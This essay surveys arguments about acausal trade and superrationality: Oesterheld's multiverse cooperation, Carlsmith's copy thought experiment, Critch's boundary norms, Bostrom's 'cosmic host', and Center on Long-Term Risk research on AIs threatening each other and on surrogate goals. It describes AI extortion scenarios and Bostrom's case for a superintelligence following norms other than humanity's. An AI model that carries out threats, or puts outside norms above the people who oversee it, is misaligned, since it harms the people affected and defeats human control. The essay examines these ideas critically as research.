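Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) considers what we could gain from distant agents, which have so far appeared mainly as a danger. It starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. But whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by defecting.

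Hofstadter tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. Suppose you expect a share a of the others to cooperate if you do, and a share b if you don't. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 38a > 38b + 5, which means when a − b is above about 0.13. For instance, if deciding to cooperate raises your estimate of the share who will cooperate from 40 to 60 per cent, you expect to gain $7.60 and give up $5. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

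The link can be much weaker if there are more players. In a game with a million, three extra people cooperating would be worth $6 to you, so your choice only has to be evidence about three people in a million. Oesterheld thinks superrationality makes little difference on Earth, because we usually have much better evidence about what other people will do. But he also thinks we probably live in a universe, or multiverse, vast enough to contain many beings who reason as we do. We can't observe them, so our own choices are some of the best evidence we have about theirs.

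He gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or help to create a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares only about art and other interesting things lives in a world that already has plenty of them, but also a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If each does what the other wants, both are much better off. Assuming that the second agent's help would be worth 100 to the first, the first should help if her choice makes it more than one percentage point more likely that the second will help her.

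Oesterheld concludes that everyone who reasons like this should try to satisfy the same weighted combination of all their values. They should even help agents who can do nothing for them, because agents they cannot help may be making the same decision about them. The argument requires only that similar reasoners tend to reach similar conclusions, that some of them care about what happens here, and that we can reasonably guess what they want. Nobody has to simulate anyone in particular, and the arrangement differs from both ordinary trade and the mutual prediction in earlier accounts of acausal trade.

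Joseph Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) defends the first step with a simpler case, in which you are a deterministic AI that cares only about its own money. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it light years away and gives it exactly the same experiences as you. Each of you can take $1,000 or send the other $1,000,000. Carlsmith points out that whatever you draw on the whiteboard in your room will also appear on the one in your copy's room, despite the distance. He thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000, and that people can in some sense control events they do not cause, including events in the past. But he finds this disorienting and is unsure how much follows from it for people, who have no perfect copies that we know of.

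Oesterheld recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future superintelligences reason correctly about decision theory. A person who agreed with him would pursue their own values less single-mindedly, and would do something for other people's values whenever the benefit was large and the sacrifice small. Much of this is good advice for other reasons, so someone who follows it loses little if the argument fails. But this also makes it hard to tell how much the argument about distant civilizations adds to the case for it.

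### Norms among civilizations

Critch thinks that stories about acausal trade place too much emphasis on two parties simulating each other. Such simulations may never finish, so he would have two civilizations reason about each other with proofs instead, which he expects to be much cheaper. He points to a result in mathematical logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both civilizations do their part, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Each civilization adopts a rule of doing its part if it can prove that provable cooperation would lead to actual cooperation. It then follows in six lines that both cooperate:

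1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because if x is provable, so is whatever follows from it by logic.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the rule they have adopted.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither side has to run a copy of the other, and the reasoning ends even though each side's choice depends on the other's.

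Critch also doubts that trading with one partner at a time makes sense. He thinks a civilization would do better to work out what many others value and provide that, so they all have a reason to reward it. It could also help decide what the others accept, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people have long tried to reason their way to principles that anyone could endorse. He guesses that the most widely shared norms concern respect for boundaries. For example, people should get consent before entering someone's home, companies should not have free access to each other's bank accounts, and aliens should get our consent before they visit.

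In such a society, an AI that tortured people to influence the past would probably be breaking the rules. Critch wrote the post partly to comfort people. He had proved some theorems about acausal trade and come to believe that it contains no powerful information hazards that survive careful thought. But one reader, who had been worrying for about ten months, wrote that replacing simulations with arguments about what some entity might do made the whole thing "a bit more scary".

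The commenter who mentioned spirals agreed that civilizations would use abstract reasoning more than simulation but doubted much of the rest. Proofs about real minds may be impossible to find in practice, and results like Payor's lemma apply to very simple agents. Critch has also offered little mathematics to support his view about boundaries. He later explained that while trying to define an agent mathematically, he had noticed that others tend to respect the boundaries of agents that last for a long time. But this may be because violating those boundaries leaves the violator worse off. Another reader argued that people respect each other's boundaries because victims can fight back, which humans may be unable to do against an advanced AI. A very powerful civilization might see little reason to include humans, or might hold our treatment of animals against us.

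Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and says the norms are no substitute for work on AI safety. Someone he persuaded would mostly try to be kinder, more honest and more careful about consent, and would be slow to accept any supposed cosmic norm.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom makes a related but more demanding argument. The cosmic host is whatever being or group of beings has the most influence at the largest scale, such as alien superintelligences, the people running our simulation or a god. Bostrom suggests that the host's preferences or agreements may amount to a set of norms, and that we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. He thinks insisting that human norms prevail at any cost could be arrogant, given how weak we are by comparison.

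This would affect AI developers most. They would ask whether an AI would be a good neighbour to other civilizations as well as whether it serves humanity. The moral reason is easier to accept than the prudential one, since doing what powerful beings want because they are powerful is uncomfortably close to what Roko's donors were supposed to do. The proposal also depends on knowing what the norms are. A superintelligence would probably be better at working that out than we are, which brings Bostrom close to Yudkowsky's advice to leave such questions to an AI.

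### Preparing AIs for threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that tries to prevent extreme suffering, gives a more practical reason for studying threats. Its researchers worry less about AIs threatening people who lived before them than about powerful AIs threatening each other. These AIs may act on behalf of different companies or countries, and may be able to read each other's programs and make commitments that humans could not. If negotiations break down, one of them may carry out a terrible threat. Designers will have fewer ways to prevent this once AIs have made their commitments.

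Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing extreme suffering, described a possible defence called a surrogate goal. You give your AI an additional goal that does not matter to anyone, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. If the AI responds to threats to make the sphere just as it would to threats against what you really care about, an extortionist may as well threaten to make the sphere. If the extortionist then carries out that threat, the result is only a useless platinum sphere.

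Suppose a hospital's AI deals with extortionists who threaten to delete patient records. Deletion costs the hospital 100. In nine cases out of ten the AI pays a ransom of 20, and in the tenth the talks fail and the extortionists carry out the threat. On average, the hospital loses 18 in ransoms and 10 in damage. With a surrogate goal, it still loses 18 in ransoms, but the threats that are carried out do it no harm. The extortionists get as much money as before, so they have no reason to object.

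The AI has to care about the surrogate goal, the sphere, as much as it cares about the records. If it cares less, extortionists will keep threatening the records, and if it cares more, they can demand larger ransoms and more of them will try. Extortionists must also believe that the AI really has the goal, even though they can see why someone gave it one. And the AI must not spend the hospital's money looking for platinum spheres. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have studied a more general version of the idea: ways to change what negotiating agents do so that none of the people they represent can end up worse off.

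A surrogate goal makes threats less destructive but doesn't prevent them, whereas a policy of refusing to give in is supposed to stop people from making them. An AI could have both, in case someone threatens it despite the policy. This is one reason for the Center to study threats even if Yudkowsky is right about refusing them. Humans can't adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody can decide to dread a platinum sphere as much as torture, so the work gives frightened readers nothing they can act on now. Researchers, however, could test whether AI systems give in to threats and whether a surrogate goal changes their behaviour in other situations.

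### Where the advice diverges

Nobody giving this advice recommends sending money to an AI project out of fear. For someone who neither builds AI nor studies it, the most demanding recommendation is to be somewhat more generous towards people with different values. The disagreements matter more for research and the design of AIs.

Oesterheld's argument depends most on whether human choices are linked to those of distant agents. Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 friends, chosen partly because he expected them to reason well, and 14 defected while 6 cooperated. Philosophers are similarly divided about Newcomb's problem. If intelligent people from one culture split on the same question, the average link between a human and an alien is probably weak. But a weak link might be enough in a large enough universe, and Oesterheld can add that the relevant beings are those who have already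 thought about superrationality, and that they may be more alike. One of Critch's readers on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a similar boundary, counting as partners everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them.

Blackmail by a particular AI also requires you to know what that AI will do to you, whereas cooperating in Oesterheld's way requires only a rough idea of what many agents want. Humans could therefore know too little to be threatened but enough to cooperate. Superrational reasoning gives you another reason to refuse threats, because your refusal is evidence that people who think like you will refuse too, which leaves anyone making such threats with less to gain.

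It is less clear that people can always tell cooperation from giving in. When a civilization adopts a norm because many others will reward it, that looks like a trade. If the others would also punish refusal, whether they are making a threat depends on what they would have done anyway and what they are entitled to do. Critch's emphasis on consent makes such cases easier to classify. Bostrom's prudential argument leaves more of them unresolved, because a weak civilization may have good reason to follow a strong one's rules whether or not they are fair.

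People also disagree about whether thinking about all this in advance is dangerous. In 2014 Yudkowsky still thought it might be, while Critch sees no serious hazard. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, posted to LessWrong in April 2026, however, warns anxious readers that by reading on they risk bringing about what they fear. Other users voted it down to minus eight. The Center on Long-Term Risk has more to gain from early work than that post's readers do, because it hopes to change AIs that don't exist yet. Its research could also teach extortionists something, which is a reason to be careful about what it publishes, but hardly a reason to put off the work until AIs are already threatening each other.
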